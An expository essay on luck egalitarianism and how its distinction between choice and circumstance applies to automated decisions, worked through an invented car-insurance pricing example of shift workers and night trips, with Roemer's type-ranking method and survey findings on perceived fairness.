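# Choice and circumstance in automated decisions: training and auditing models to penalise only what people chose

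## Holding people responsible only for what they choose

Luck egalitarianism is a family of views in political philosophy which hold that inequality is unjust when it comes from unchosen luck, and may be just when it comes from choices for which people are responsible. Philosophers developed these views with taxes, incomes and public services in mind. The views are also relevant to automated decisions, because insurers, lenders, employers and public agencies now use statistical models to decide what a person pays or receives, and many of those models use records of what the person has done, such as how she drove, whether she repaid a loan or how often she changed jobs.

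Upbringing, working hours, neighbourhood and inherited traits all shape people's conduct, so a penalty on conduct can be a penalty on *circumstance*, meaning a fact about a person's situation or make-up for which she is not responsible. A system that penalises conduct and ignores birth may therefore be less acceptable to a luck egalitarian than it first appears.

### Choice and luck in political philosophy

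The modern debate grew out of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls compared each person's starting point to the result of two lotteries, a social one for family and class and a natural one for biological potential. Nobody deserves the result of a lottery, so nobody can claim to have earned a good start in life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* traces the central place of luck in later theories of justice to this argument. But scholars disagree about how far Rawls himself was a luck egalitarian, and some philosophers who are usually given that label dislike it.

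A society that cancelled the effects of both lotteries might still let people become unequal through their own choices. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, imagined two people with identical tastes, abilities and resources who gamble for high stakes, leaving one rich and the other poor. He thought it would be wrong to insist on making them equal again. He said the same of someone who gives up personal comfort to save the whales, and of someone who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste. None of these people has done anything blameworthy. Arneson's claim is about who should bear the consequences of a choice, and one can accept it without thinking the choice was bad. Similarly, a surcharge on night driving need not imply that driving at night is wrong.

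Ronald Dworkin built a theory around this idea in a two-part 1981 article, *What Is Equality?*. He wanted each person's share of resources to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) treats these two terms as central to his position. In his view, people may end up with more because they invest instead of spending or take more profitable work, but not because they were born with more talent.

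Dworkin divided luck into two kinds to identify the outcomes that a person has to live with. *Option luck* is how a deliberate gamble turns out, where the person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. *Brute luck* is how all other risks turn out. A writer in Boston Review illustrates the difference with two road accidents. A person hit on a pedestrian crossing by a truck running a red light has bad brute luck. A jaywalker hit by a truck has bad option luck, because he took a gamble he did not need to take. Dworkin thought that equality requires compensation for bad brute luck but not for bad option luck, provided that people had fair shares to begin with.

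The availability of insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. Going blind from a genetic condition is brute luck, but if the person had declined reasonably priced cover against blindness, Dworkin counted the refusal itself as a gamble, so the poverty that follows the blindness is bad option luck. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this works only where suitable cover exists and people can afford it. Where the price is unreasonable, the loss remains at least partly brute luck. This caveat is relevant to disputes about the price of insurance itself, because an insurer that charges more for an unchosen risk also makes protection against that risk more expensive.

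Many cases mix the two kinds of luck. Suppose a farmer must choose between a 75% chance that cold weather will destroy his crop and a 70% chance that a flood will. He chooses the first and loses the crop. He could have avoided that risk only by taking one nearly as bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such a loss as mostly brute luck, since his choice could barely change his prospects. On this account, one has to ask how much better a person's alternative was, not just whether there was one.

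Arneson's own theory, equal opportunity for welfare, centres on the quality of people's alternatives. It represents a person's possible lives as a tree of choices, in which each path has an expected amount of welfare. (Welfare, for Arneson, is the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences a person would have after careful and well-informed thought.) Equal opportunity requires that the best path in one person's tree be worth as much as the best path in another's, the second-best as much as the second-best, and so on. But one person may be worse at spotting the good paths or sticking to them, so Arneson also required that people be equally able to use their options, unless the options themselves make up for the difference in ability or the people are responsible for that difference. He thought people should answer for the foreseeable results of their voluntary choices only when these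 conditions are met. A record of someone's behaviour contains the path she took but very little about her other options.

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agreed that choice should matter but thought that Arneson wanted to equalise too narrow a good and that Dworkin had drawn his line in the wrong place. Cohen proposed equal access to advantage, which covers both resources and welfare. Under his test, a person who could have avoided a disadvantage has no claim to compensation. If she could not have avoided it but could overcome it now, she can ask for help with the cost of overcoming it, but ordinarily not for compensation as well. If she could do neither, the disadvantage is involuntary and egalitarians should compensate her for it.

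Two characters in Cohen's article show where he disagrees with Dworkin. Louis, whom Cohen took from Dworkin, has trained himself to need vintage claret and plovers' eggs to be as content as other people. Neither philosopher would subsidise him. Paul loves photography, which he cannot afford, and hates fishing, which he can, and he could not have helped either feeling. Dworkin would give Paul nothing, because his theory compensates people for what they lack in resources and capacities but leaves them to bear the cost of their preferences. Cohen would help Paul, because Paul did not choose to have an expensive preference. They would also differ over a driver who loves empty roads at midnight and never chose to love them. Dworkin would leave her to bear the cost of those trips, but under Cohen's view she may have a claim to compensation.

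Critics have attacked the whole approach, partly for being harsh on people who choose badly. But the basic distinction between choice and circumstance is widely accepted, and it is the one a designer of an automated system will try first.

### How conduct becomes a price

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, divide an automated decision system into a prediction task and a decision task. For the prediction, an organisation collects records of $n$ past cases, each with a list of attributes $v_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ that followed. A learning algorithm searches for a function $g$ that maps attributes onto outcomes, and the system uses it to compute a predicted outcome $\hat{y} = g(v)$ for a new person with attributes $v$. For the decision, the organisation feeds $\hat{y}$ into a rule that determines what the person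 gets. They give the example of an employment agency that uses job history and demographic data to predict whether someone will still be out of work six months after registering, and allocates places on support programmes based on that prediction.

The decision rule varies. A car insurer adds a margin to the predicted cost of a driver's claims and quotes the total as the price. A credit bureau converts a predicted chance of default into a score, and a lender picks a cut-off and refuses everyone below it.

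The algorithm gives an attribute weight only to the extent that doing so improves the fit to past outcomes, regardless of whether the person is responsible for that attribute. It treats a habit someone could drop tomorrow the same way as her place of birth. People have to introduce the distinction between choice and luck themselves, through the attributes they allow into $v$ or the rule they apply to $\hat{y}$.

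The obvious way to hold people responsible only for what they choose is to keep the model's inputs about conduct and drop those about birth. A driver who finds out that night trips raise her premium can lower it by making fewer of them, but she cannot change who her parents are. Conduct also seems to meet Arneson's two conditions for responsibility, since people mostly act voluntarily and can often foresee what will follow. And if a customer complains, the insurer can tell her that the price reflects what she did and that another driver who did the same would pay the same.

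### What the COMPAS variables had in common

*Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) was an early statement of the problem for machine learning. It surveyed what political philosophy could offer computer scientists who were defining fairness mathematically. One of its cases is COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant in the United States is to reoffend. The public controversy over COMPAS had been about race, particularly the score's different effects on African American and white defendants. The system did not use race as a variable, but it did use variables such as whether a person's family, social circle or neighbourhood had higher rates of crime.

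Binns saw two separate objections to those variables. The first, which most of the commentary had pursued, is that they correlate with race in the United States. The second is that they don't result from the defendant's choices, which would count against them even if they had no connection with race. A white defendant with a brother in prison therefore has a complaint too. This means a luck egalitarian suspects more variables than a lawyer who starts from *protected traits*, the characteristics such as race or sex that the law limits as grounds for treating people differently.

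Binns acknowledged that chosen and unchosen factors are harder to separate than they look. Some people do choose their neighbourhood, the well-off more often than the poor. Binns also suggested that someone who chooses to stay in a high-crime area to do some good there may deserve protection from the bad consequences of that choice. In simple cases, a designer might mark each variable as chosen or unchosen. More often, the data leave out the facts that bear on a person's responsibility, such as her economic circumstances and life experience. The paper is a conceptual argument with no experiment, and it gives no procedure for the harder cases. Its point about missing data has nonetheless held up, since designers have a record of what a person did but not of the situation in which she did it.

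A further problem is that a single variable can contain both choice and luck. Binns's later paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020), discusses a proposal by Heidari and colleagues to divide the attributes in a dataset into circumstance and *effort*. Effort here means the part of a person's conduct for which she is responsible, whether or not it involves exertion. In Binns's example of college admissions, an applicant's test score reflects both effort and circumstance. She studied and sat the paper, but her parents may also have been able to pay for expensive test tuition. Having such parents is brute luck, which a luck egalitarian thinks should not improve anyone's chances. No column in the data separates the effort from the luck.

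A score like this can act as a *proxy*, a feature that gives the system information about a circumstance or protected trait it is not meant to use. Removing parental income from the model would not remove all of its influence, because income also affects the test score.

### A car insurer that counts night trips

An invented example makes the problem exact. A car insurer sets prices by the number of night trips a driver makes each month, $N$. Half of its drivers are day workers, who average 4 night trips, and half are shift workers, who average 12. Inside each group the standard deviation is 3, so drivers in the same kind of job still differ a good deal. The expected yearly cost of a driver's claims, in dollars, is

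$$100 + 10N + 60S,$$

where $S$ is 1 for a shift worker and 0 for a day worker. The extra 60 is there because shift workers drive on worse roads. Assume too that nobody in the example chose their shift pattern.

| | Night trips | Base | Cost of night trips | Cost of worse roads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average day worker | 4 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 140 |
| Average shift worker | 12 | 100 | 120 | 60 | 280 |

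The average shift worker costs the insurer twice as much as the average day worker. The eight additional night trips account for 80 of the 140 difference, and the roads account for the other 60.

Night trips are conduct, so the insurer could say in good faith that it charges only for what drivers do. But the number of night trips is also a strong proxy for shift work. If the counts in each group roughly follow a bell curve, classifying drivers with more than eight night trips as shift workers, and the rest as day workers, would be correct about nine times in ten. If the insurer deletes the shift-work column from its data, the night-trip counts still contain most of that information.

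An insurance price is a charge for running a risk, and the insurer sets it before anyone knows how the risk will turn out. Luck in the outcome therefore doesn't affect the price in this example, and two drivers with the same expected cost pay the same even if only one of them crashes. It is still disputed whether the risk was a gamble the driver chose to take.

A shift worker who makes 15 night trips a month has an expected cost of 310, which is 170 more than the average day worker's. Sixty of that comes from the roads, and by Cohen's test she seems to have a good claim not to pay it, since she could not have avoided the shifts that put her there. But someone has to pay the 60, and if the insurer spreads it over all its customers, every day worker pays 30 towards a risk he did not choose either.

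Another 80 comes from the average shift worker making eight more night trips a month than the average day worker. She made those trips, and a day worker who drove eight more nights a month to see friends would add the same 80 to the insurer's costs. But he could stay at home, while she might lose her job if she did. Like the farmer, she had an alternative, but it may not have been much better than the risk she took.

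The last 30 comes from the three trips she makes beyond the average for shift workers. These trips look most like her own choice, unless her manager gave her more night shifts than her colleagues got, which the insurer's records would not show. Which part of a shift worker's higher price, if any, may the insurer charge her?

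## Deciding which conduct a person should answer for

Whether the insurer may charge a shift worker for her night trips depends on a test of responsibility, and philosophers have proposed several. The tests give the same answers in extreme cases but different answers about ordinary conduct. Suppose the insurer also records whether each customer smokes, whether she pays bills late and which dialect she speaks on the phone, and that all of these help to predict claims. The insurer has to decide which of the four features, including night driving, a customer should answer for.

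### Four tests and four features

Under a *control* test, something is a matter of luck for a person if she does not control it and never did. Under a *choice* test, it is luck unless it results, in an appropriate way, from a choice she made. The two tests usually give the same answer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who cannot decide whether to prevent something and then finds that it is too late. He controlled the outcome without choosing it. People often pay bills late this way. A customer who leaves the envelope on the kitchen table until the due date has passed has control over the payment but never chooses to be late.

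Choice alone is a weak standard, as the farmer's choice between cold and flood showed, so many philosophers also consider the person's alternatives. In *When bad things happen to good people*, Thaysen and Albertsen (2016) quote the philosopher Shlomi Segall's definition of brute luck as the outcome of conduct that it would have been unreasonable to expect the person to avoid. They find the idea underdeveloped, and a designer using it would still have to decide what is unreasonable, given the money, health and obligations at stake.

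Dworkin would leave Paul to pay for his own photography. He thinks a person should bear the cost of her conduct if she identifies with the preference behind it, but he treats a craving she wishes she did not have as a kind of handicap, and so as part of her circumstances.

*How to be a Responsibility-Sensitive Egalitarian* argues that responsibility matters to justice because people have valuable practices of holding one another responsible, which serve fairness, choice and respect, and not because we wish to remove luck from people's lives. A designer who adopted this view would look at how people treat smokers or late payers when they treat such people well, including which excuses they accept.

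Applied to the insurer's file, the tests come out roughly as follows.

| | Control | Reasonable alternatives | Identification | Social practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night driving | Answers for it | Answers for an evening out, perhaps not for a night shift | Answers for it if she likes driving at night | Answers for it, but work may excuse her |
| Smoking | Answers for it if she could once have avoided the habit | Depends on how hard it is for her to stop | Answers for it if content, not if she hates the craving | Answers for it as an adult, less so if she began as a child |
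| Late payment | Answers for it if the money was there | Does not if the alternative was going without food | Answers for it if she preferred to spend the money | Answers for it, but late wages excuse her |
| Dialect | Mostly does not, as she learnt it as a child | Does not | Seems to answer for it | Does not |

The control test and Dworkin's test can disagree about smokers. A woman who began at thirteen, is heavily dependent and enjoys every cigarette has a good excuse under the control test but none under Dworkin's. A man who started at thirty, knowing the risks, and has since tried five times to stop is responsible under the control test because he once had control, but Dworkin could treat his craving as a handicap. An insurer that records only whether someone smokes cannot tell these two people apart.

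Dialect is more awkward, because many people are proud of the way they speak and would not change it if they could. Cohen faced a similar problem with religion. Most believers did not choose their faith, but it would be odd for them to seek compensation for the guilt it makes them feel. So he amended his view to say that something is not bad luck for a person if she would choose it. His reasoning suggests that a dialect speaker still should not have to pay a surcharge for her dialect. The believer's guilt is bound up with his belief, but the surcharge comes from the insurer, and she would not choose it even though she would choose the dialect.

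That answer depends on separating conduct from its price, and driving requires the same separation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who deliberately develops a taste for spending her free time driving, when she can reasonably expect petrol to stay cheap. Then the price rises sharply. She is responsible for liking to drive but not for how expensive it has become, which one might call bad price luck. Similarly, a customer who made a habit of driving at midnight when each night trip per month added 10 to her premium could say she is responsible for the habit but not for a later increase to 30.

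The practice-based account handles dialect most easily, because it is bad manners to hold a caller's accent against them. But many people do judge speakers by their accents, and that is also a social practice. The account covers only valuable practices, so anyone using it still has to decide which practices are fair and respectful, and some of the disagreement between the other tests will recur when they do.

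### The objection that nobody chooses

Determinists object that nobody chooses anything in the sense that these tests require. Their argument relies on a *regression principle*, which holds that if the causes of something are a matter of luck for a person, so is the thing itself. On this principle, a reckless driver is responsible for her recklessness only if she is responsible for what caused it, such as her temper, and for what caused her temper, and so on back to a time before she was born. She cannot be responsible for events before her birth, so she is not responsible for how she drives. Most philosophers think that if this argument is right, luck egalitarianism turns into equality of outcome. Every driver in the insurance example would then pay 210, the average of 140 and 280, however often she went out at night.

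One reply is that the principle must be wrong, because it never allows people to hold each other responsible, which they do all the time. Thomas Nagel thought the principle was harder to dismiss. In his view, it is more than a hasty generalisation from a few clear cases, because people also find it convincing when they think about new ones. Anyone who rejects the principle but agrees that severe deprivation in childhood excuses an adult offender needs another explanation of what excuses him.

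Compatibilists, who think responsibility can exist in a deterministic world, have proposed conditions for it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible when her action comes from a process, such as normal deliberation, that is sensitive enough to reasons, and when she has taken responsibility for that process. Susan Hurley looked instead at how the person acquired her ways of responding to reasons, and required that they match fairly well the reasons that actually exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether either proposal deals with offenders from deprived backgrounds.

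An insurer could look for sensitivity to reasons. If drivers make fewer night trips when the charge per trip goes up, their driving responds to reasons. A shift worker who makes as many trips as before may be responding to reasons just as well, since her wages are a stronger reason than the surcharge. So the compatibilist can show that she is capable of answering for her conduct without showing that her options were good enough to justify the surcharge. A compatibilist may therefore still think that choice justifies very little inequality.

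The insurer can exclude conduct that would have happened whatever reasons the person had to avoid it, such as a crash during a first epileptic seizure, and then ask whether the person had alternatives in the remaining cases. It does not have to settle the problem of free will first, and its customers would not all accept the same solution.

### Anderson's critique

*Justice and Solidarity* (2015) argues that an acceptable idea of personal responsibility depends on a theory of distributive justice, and so cannot limit that theory from outside. On this view, what citizens must take responsibility for follows from the kind of social unity that suits a liberal democracy. If so, a designer cannot first settle what people are responsible for and then work out what is fair, as the discussion so far has assumed.

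Anderson (1999) made a better-known attack in *What Is the Point of Equality?*. She argued that egalitarians had become preoccupied with undeserved bad luck and had lost sight of their political aims of ending oppression and creating a community whose members stand as equals. On her account, luck egalitarianism denies some citizens the social conditions of freedom because their losses are their own fault. The standard example is an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn, causes a crash and is left without treatment. Anderson also thought the view insults the people it does help, because they receive support only after the state has classed them as inferior. She said that officials would have to make intrusive and demeaning judgements about people's capacity to run their lives in order to decide who is responsible for what. Jonathan Wolff developed this worry into an objection about humiliating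 disclosure.

Anderson's alternative, democratic equality, guarantees all law-abiding citizens effective access to the social conditions of their freedom at all times, however they have behaved. She limits the cost by guaranteeing only certain goods and leaving people responsible for the rest. For an insurer, it therefore matters what the cover is for. A driver with a bad record may lose her job if her premium becomes unaffordable and there is no bus. On Anderson's view, the driver could have a claim to affordable cover, whereas the owner of a vintage sports car would not.

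Christiano (1999) argued that luck egalitarians need not accept her description of their view, and Arneson (1999) wrote that they accept inequalities that arise from faulty conduct as well as from voluntary choice. Faulty conduct covers more than choice. It would include the customer who left her bill on the kitchen table, if forgetting it was her fault.

Cohen claimed only that people should be as equal as possible within limits set by other values. A hospital can therefore treat the uninsured driver because it would be cruel not to, even if fairness does not demand it. This reply is unlikely to satisfy Anderson, because the driver would be treated out of mercy, when she thinks he is owed treatment as a citizen.

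Marc Fleurbaey thought that justice requires society to help a motorcyclist who knowingly rides without a helmet and is seriously hurt, because nobody should end up very badly off. Followers of Dworkin would call this help charity, and would think it unfair for the rider to make others pay for his gamble. Peter Vallentyne took a position between them. In his view, a society may tax people whose gambles succeed and compensate those whose gambles fail, much as compulsory insurance does, provided it announces the rules in advance. It must redistribute in this way if doing so makes everyone's initial opportunities more valuable.

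Luck egalitarians also object that if Anderson sets her threshold low, she has no reason to prefer helping the worse-off to helping the better-off once everybody has reached it, while a high threshold would require prudent people to rescue foolish ones repeatedly. Some add that she has changed the subject from which distributions are fair to what people owe one another. That reply is less useful to an insurer, since setting a price both distributes money and treats a customer in a particular way.

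### Creating a cost and moving it

Thaysen and Albertsen discuss another of Anderson's cases, people who look after dependants. These carers are often poorer because they chose care over full-time paid work, so luck egalitarianism seems to require leaving them poorer. Thaysen and Albertsen think this is plainly unfair, and trace the mistake to a missing distinction. A person *creates* a disadvantage if somebody suffers it because of her conduct and nobody would have otherwise. She merely *distributes* it if somebody would have suffered it anyway and her conduct determined who. They propose that people should answer only for the disadvantages they create.

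In their main example, a brick is about to hit a pedestrian, and a bystander pushes him clear and is hit herself. She chose to be there, so standard luck egalitarianism would give her nothing. But without her the brick would have injured the pedestrian, who would have had a claim to compensation, so paying her the same amount costs everyone else nothing extra. If her rescue foreseeably did more harm than necessary, she must bear the excess because she created it.

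Suppose one of the insurer's shift workers is a nurse whose ward needs someone on duty at three in the morning. If she turned down the shift, a colleague would drive in instead, and the insurer's expected cost would be about the same. Under Thaysen and Albertsen's principle, she has a good case against paying the 120 for her twelve night trips. If she could easily have taken a night bus for two of them, she would answer for those two and pay 20.

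The argument weakens when the trip is needed only because of a choice someone made. A warehouse may run all night only to promise next-day delivery. A picker who drives there isn't saving anyone from harm, even though another picker would have made the trip if she hadn't. The distinction also doesn't help the uninsured driver who made the illegal turn, because he created the cost.

Two rival proposals give different results for the nurse. Arneson suggested that we might regard a morally required choice as forced, which would help her only if she had a duty to take the shift. Nir Eyal proposed that a disadvantage is unjust unless the person *culpably* chose to risk it. An insurer that followed Eyal could charge extra for drunk driving but hardly ever for driving at night, so most pricing based on behaviour would disappear.

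### Reasons to use conduct that do not depend on responsibility

An insurer might defend its use of trip records as a way of treating people as individuals, without any theory of responsibility. The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson has argued that decision-makers ought to treat people this way, which means giving reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how a person has shaped her life through her own choices. It also means not judging her choices in a way that belittles her ability to make them.

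A shift worker who drives on only four nights a month might have an expected cost of 200. An insurer that has her trip records but charges her the shift workers' average of 280 ignores what she has done with her life, and Eidelson's idea explains what is wrong with that. But 60 of the 200 comes from bad roads she did not choose, and his two conditions neither remove that amount nor rule out dialect as an additional predictor. His idea answers someone who objects to being lumped in with a group, but luck egalitarians also object to charging people for circumstances they did not choose.

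Cevolini and Esposito (2025), in *Does Proactivity Affect Insurance Solidarity and Individual Responsibility?*, drew on 20 interviews about insurance schemes that track driving or lifestyle. They found that premiums still depend mainly on variables such as age, occupation and residence, rather than on the tracked behaviour. Customers who score well usually get vouchers or discounts, while those who score badly get no reward but pay no more than before, except where national rules let insurers use the scores to set prices.

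There is also an egalitarian argument for charging people according to their risk, whether or not they chose it. It is based on what each customer gains from insurance, which is the most she would pay for cover minus what she does pay. Suppose every driver would pay up to 25% more than her expected cost.

| | Expected cost | Most they would pay | Gain if price equals expected cost | Gain if everyone pays 210 |
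|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average day worker | 140 | 175 | 35 | −35 |
| Average shift worker | 280 | 350 | 70 | 140 |

The flat price makes the day worker worse off than if he had no insurance, and he would cancel his policy if the law let him. Both drivers gain under risk-based prices, and the gap between them falls from 175 to 35. Someone who takes this view can still believe that shift workers deserve help, and argue that it should come from taxes rather than from other policyholders.

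The calculation is useful because it shows that charging everyone the same price is not obviously the egalitarian policy, but it counts only the gains from insurance. The shift worker still has 140 less than the day worker to spend on everything else, which is the inequality a luck egalitarian cares about. The method also assumes that a dollar of gain is worth the same to everybody, but a customer may be willing to pay a great deal for cover because she cannot manage without her car.

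### What the public accepts

In an early study from 2018, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 576 people about the features that courts might use to predict reoffending. They proposed eight properties that could affect whether people think using a feature is fair, including its relevance, its reliability and whether it is voluntary. From a person's ratings of a feature on all eight, they could predict with over 85% accuracy whether that person would call its use fair.

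Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025), in *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, asked 999 people in the Netherlands to rate the fairness of different ways of setting premiums on a five-point scale. Only two, tracking how the customer drives and using the car's maximum speed, scored above the midpoint. Respondents thought it unfair to use postcodes or house numbers, or for a life insurer to give a discount for walking more than 10,000 steps a day, although walking, like driving, is behaviour. The researchers suggest that respondents may have been thinking of someone with sore legs or a busy schedule, or of exercise that a step counter misses.

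People who thought customers could influence a premium tended to find it fairer, and perceived influence accounted for about 54% of the variation in fairness ratings. How logical the practice seemed accounted for about 84%. The same respondents gave all these ratings in one sitting, so the correlations do not show that a sense of control causes approval. Respondents considered the price of the car an unfair basis for a premium, even though it scored above the midpoint for both influence and logic.

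Respondents also cared who would pay more. When the questionnaire described higher burglary premiums in neighbourhoods with more burglaries, and mentioned that poorer people would pay more on average, the fairness rating was 1.22 points below the midpoint. The sample included too few people with little schooling to be fully representative, and people may buy policies that they call unfair. The results don't settle what justice requires, but they suggest that many customers would not accept "it's based on behaviour" as a complete justification.

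### Sorting the insurer's file

The disagreements between the tests can be turned into questions that a designer asks about each feature.

1. What exactly would the customer answer for: the act, the habit behind it or the price the insurer puts on it?
2. What kinds of people behave this way, and what was the best alternative open to each kind?
3. If she had acted differently, would the cost have disappeared or fallen on someone else?
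4. Does the cost come from the conduct itself, or does the conduct only tend to accompany something else that is costly?
5. What happens to a customer who has to pay the full charge? Can she still get to work?

Dialect fails the fourth question because the way a person speaks does not cause crashes. Smoking may pass in life insurance, because smoking itself shortens lives, but fail in car insurance if smokers claim more only because they tend to live in busier cities. Leisure trips at night pass fairly easily, but trips to a night shift do not, since the second and third questions both count in the driver's favour. Whether late payment passes depends on whether the customer had the money.

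Some cases will stay undecided. Cohen thought there was a vast range between clear fault and clear bad luck. His example was grumpy people, because it is hard to know whether to pity or blame them. A designer therefore needs a third category for conduct that the insurer cannot fairly charge for until it knows more about the customer's situation.

The usual mistake is to label a column "behaviour" without checking whether people had a choice. Late payment gets this label because paying a bill is something people do. But a customer who forgot to pay and one whose account was empty have the same entry in the file, so the insurer charges them the same.

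## When circumstances shape the choice itself

After an insurer decides which conduct to treat as chosen, it must still decide how much of that conduct to charge for when circumstances influenced the choice. Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that even the willingness to make an effort depends on fortunate family and social circumstances. Some egalitarians who accept this would hold people responsible for what they actually chose, while others would hold them responsible only for what they would have chosen in comparable circumstances.

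Both answers have awkward results, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with imaginary people. Adam has little talent and makes little effort. Beatrice has plenty of talent and works hard, but if the two had swapped talents, each would have behaved as the other does. Claude has little talent and would work hard whatever his talent. If society rewards actual effort, Beatrice gets more than Adam, and Adam can object that he was merely unlucky not to be talented. If society also considers what people would have done with different talents, Claude gets more than Beatrice, who loses money because of something she might have done but didn't. She can object that she works exactly as hard as he does.

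### Ranking people against others in the same position

The economist John Roemer proposed a way to compare effort across circumstances without finding out what any individual would have done. *Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2013) sets it out formally.

1. Society lists the circumstances that affect the outcome and that it regards as beyond people's control.
2. It divides the population into *types*, each containing all the people who share the same circumstances.
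3. It finds each person's rank within her type. If $G^t(e)$ is the share of type $t$ whose effort is $e$ or less, someone with effort $e$ has rank $\pi = G^t(e)$.
4. It treats people with the same rank as having made the same effort, whatever their type.

In Boston Review, Roemer applied the method to smokers who develop lung cancer. Suppose the median 60-year-old white female college professor has smoked for 8 years and the median 60-year-old black male steelworker for 30. Each has smoked for longer than half the people of their own type, so Roemer regards them as equally responsible. If society pays all the professor's medical bills, it should pay all the steelworker's too.

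He argues that the distribution of smoking within a type is a fact about the type, not the doing of any one member. People aren't responsible for which type they belong to, so they aren't responsible for its distribution either, only for where they fall within it. Because society has already defined types by everything it considers beyond a person's control, he concludes that a person's position within her type must reflect her own choice.

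That last step is true only by stipulation, since any circumstance missing from the list is counted in the rank. Roemer's example is an inborn susceptibility to nicotine addiction. If doctors could measure it, society would have to add it to the list, and some smokers who had seemed irresponsible would turn out to have been unlucky. He accepts that the list is a political decision and expects the United States to choose a shorter one than Sweden.

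A rank also depends on what other people do. If the other steelworkers start smoking more, a steelworker who changes nothing gets a better rank within his type without becoming more responsible. Jenkins argues more generally in *Effort as Responsibility* that Roemer's comparisons within and between types undermine Roemer's claim to measure responsible action.

In the insurance example, judging drivers by their rank within their group can reverse the order given by their actual conduct. Suppose a shift worker makes 9 night trips a month and a day worker makes 7. By actual conduct, she is more responsible than he is, because she drives more at night. But shift workers average 12 night trips and day workers average 4, so she is 3 below her group's average and he is 3 above his. The standard deviation is 3 trips in both groups, so if trips follow a bell curve, about 84% of shift workers drive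 at night more than she does, while only about 16% of day workers drive at night more than he does. By rank, he is much more responsible. Because the two orders are opposite, no adjustment to the size of the surcharge will satisfy both approaches.

One can also read ranks as a prediction about what people would have done in other circumstances. If drivers kept their rank when they changed jobs, the shift worker would make 1 night trip a month as a day worker, and the day worker would make 15 as a shift worker. This may be about right on average but wrong about the shift worker. Perhaps she rarely goes out at night because she is tired, and would go out a lot if she had her evenings free. Roemer's argument doesn't depend on the prediction, because it rests on what she is not responsible for. An insurer that justified her price by what she would have done in a day job would be relying on the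 prediction and couldn't check it.

Roemer's aim is to make outcomes depend on rank and not on type. Let $v^t(\pi,\varphi)$ be the outcome of a person at rank $\pi$ in type $t$ under a policy $\varphi$. With full equality of opportunity, this would be the same for every type at each rank. Hardly any policy achieves that within a budget, so Roemer chooses the one that solves

$$\max_{\varphi} \int_0^1 \min_t v^t(\pi,\varphi)\,d\pi.$$

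He takes the outcome of the worst-placed type at each rank, averages these outcomes over all ranks, and picks the policy that maximises this average. He doesn't want opportunities that are equal but poor for everyone.

Roemer and Trannoy illustrate the rule with an imaginary health ministry that wants to equalise life expectancy between rich and poor people who rank equally for healthy living. Both groups get cancer, but only the poor get tuberculosis. Under the rule, the ministry spends about 13,000 dollars per case of tuberculosis and 700 per case of cancer. To maximise average life expectancy instead, it would spend about 10,600 and 1,900. A hospital applying the policy needs only a diagnosis, so no doctor has to ask whether the patient is poor or how she has lived. Roemer and Trannoy offer this as a reply to Anderson's complaint about intrusive judgements. The reply works because treatment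 depends only on the disease, whereas an insurer pricing drivers by rank would have to know their types.

### Effort that counts whatever its source

The political philosopher Brian Barry rejected Roemer's correction. Roemer and Trannoy report that he believed people should be rewarded for hard work even when it results from family culture and pressure. On this view, a student whose parents made her study every evening should still be rewarded, because she did the studying. Pomona College's *Barry on equal opportunity* (2014), a set of teaching notes, illustrates his position with a woman who genuinely wants to be a housewife. Tracing her wish to social influences doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with her living that way. Barry accepted inequalities that come from traits people regard as their own, but was suspicious of those that come from influences they do not welcome.

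Dworkin opposed Roemer for a similar reason. He thought it was disrespectful not to hold people responsible for their preferences. Roemer replied with the case of a child who grows up in a poor home without books, comes to care little about education and sees this attitude as part of who he is. Dworkin would seemingly have to leave him with the low income that results. Roemer would compensate him, because the attitude came from conditions he did not control. The case is also hard for Barry if the child welcomes the influence that held him back.

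On Barry's view, the shift worker is responsible for nine trips and the day worker for seven. Each driver can count those trips and knows that one fewer will make a difference, but can't see a rank, which changes whenever other drivers change their habits. But if a shift worker and a day worker both make four night trips, they deserve equal credit on Barry's view, even though very few shift workers manage to keep their night trips that low.

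Organisations have a further reason to look at actual conduct. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) point out in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* that a bank needs customers who will repay their loans, not customers who would have repaid them in better circumstances. They add that ranking candidates within types gives an employer no guidance on choosing between the best candidates of different types. The same applies to the insurer, because the shift worker with 9 trips has an expected cost of 250 and the day worker with 7 has one of 170, whatever their ranks. This is a reason to use actual conduct when predicting claims, but it doesn't follow that the shift worker must pay the whole predicted cost herself. An insurer can predict accurately and then adjust prices for rank.

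Arif Khan and colleagues also doubt that anyone can divide a person's achievements into effort and circumstance. They imagine a child born into a circus family who has a gift for acrobatics. The family encourages the gift, the child practises harder, and the family encourages it further. Her success comes from both her circumstances and her own work, and nobody can sensibly separate the two. They think this is unfair only when a circumstance helps or hinders people across a wide range of careers, rather than in one trade. By that standard, the night-trip surcharge would look worse if lenders and employers also penalised habits that go with shift work.

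Adam Swift, another political philosopher, argues that parents who read to their children give them an advantage over other children, but that family life would lose something valuable if society tried to stop them. So some of the influence that families have on their children's efforts is legitimate, even though it leaves the children unequal. Roemer partly agrees. He sees no need to compensate a child who wants to be a coal miner because a parent loves the life and passed on the wish, but he would compensate the child if the parent encouraged the wish only because he thought no other career was open to the child.

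### How much the disagreement changes the figures

Jusot, Tubeuf and Trannoy (2013), in *Circumstances and Efforts*, tested whether the choice between Roemer's, Barry's and Swift's views matters in practice. They used French survey data on health and divided the inequality they could explain between circumstances and efforts, treating the link between the two according to each view in turn. Circumstances accounted for about 46% of health inequality on each view. They concluded that the choice of principle makes little difference to the result.

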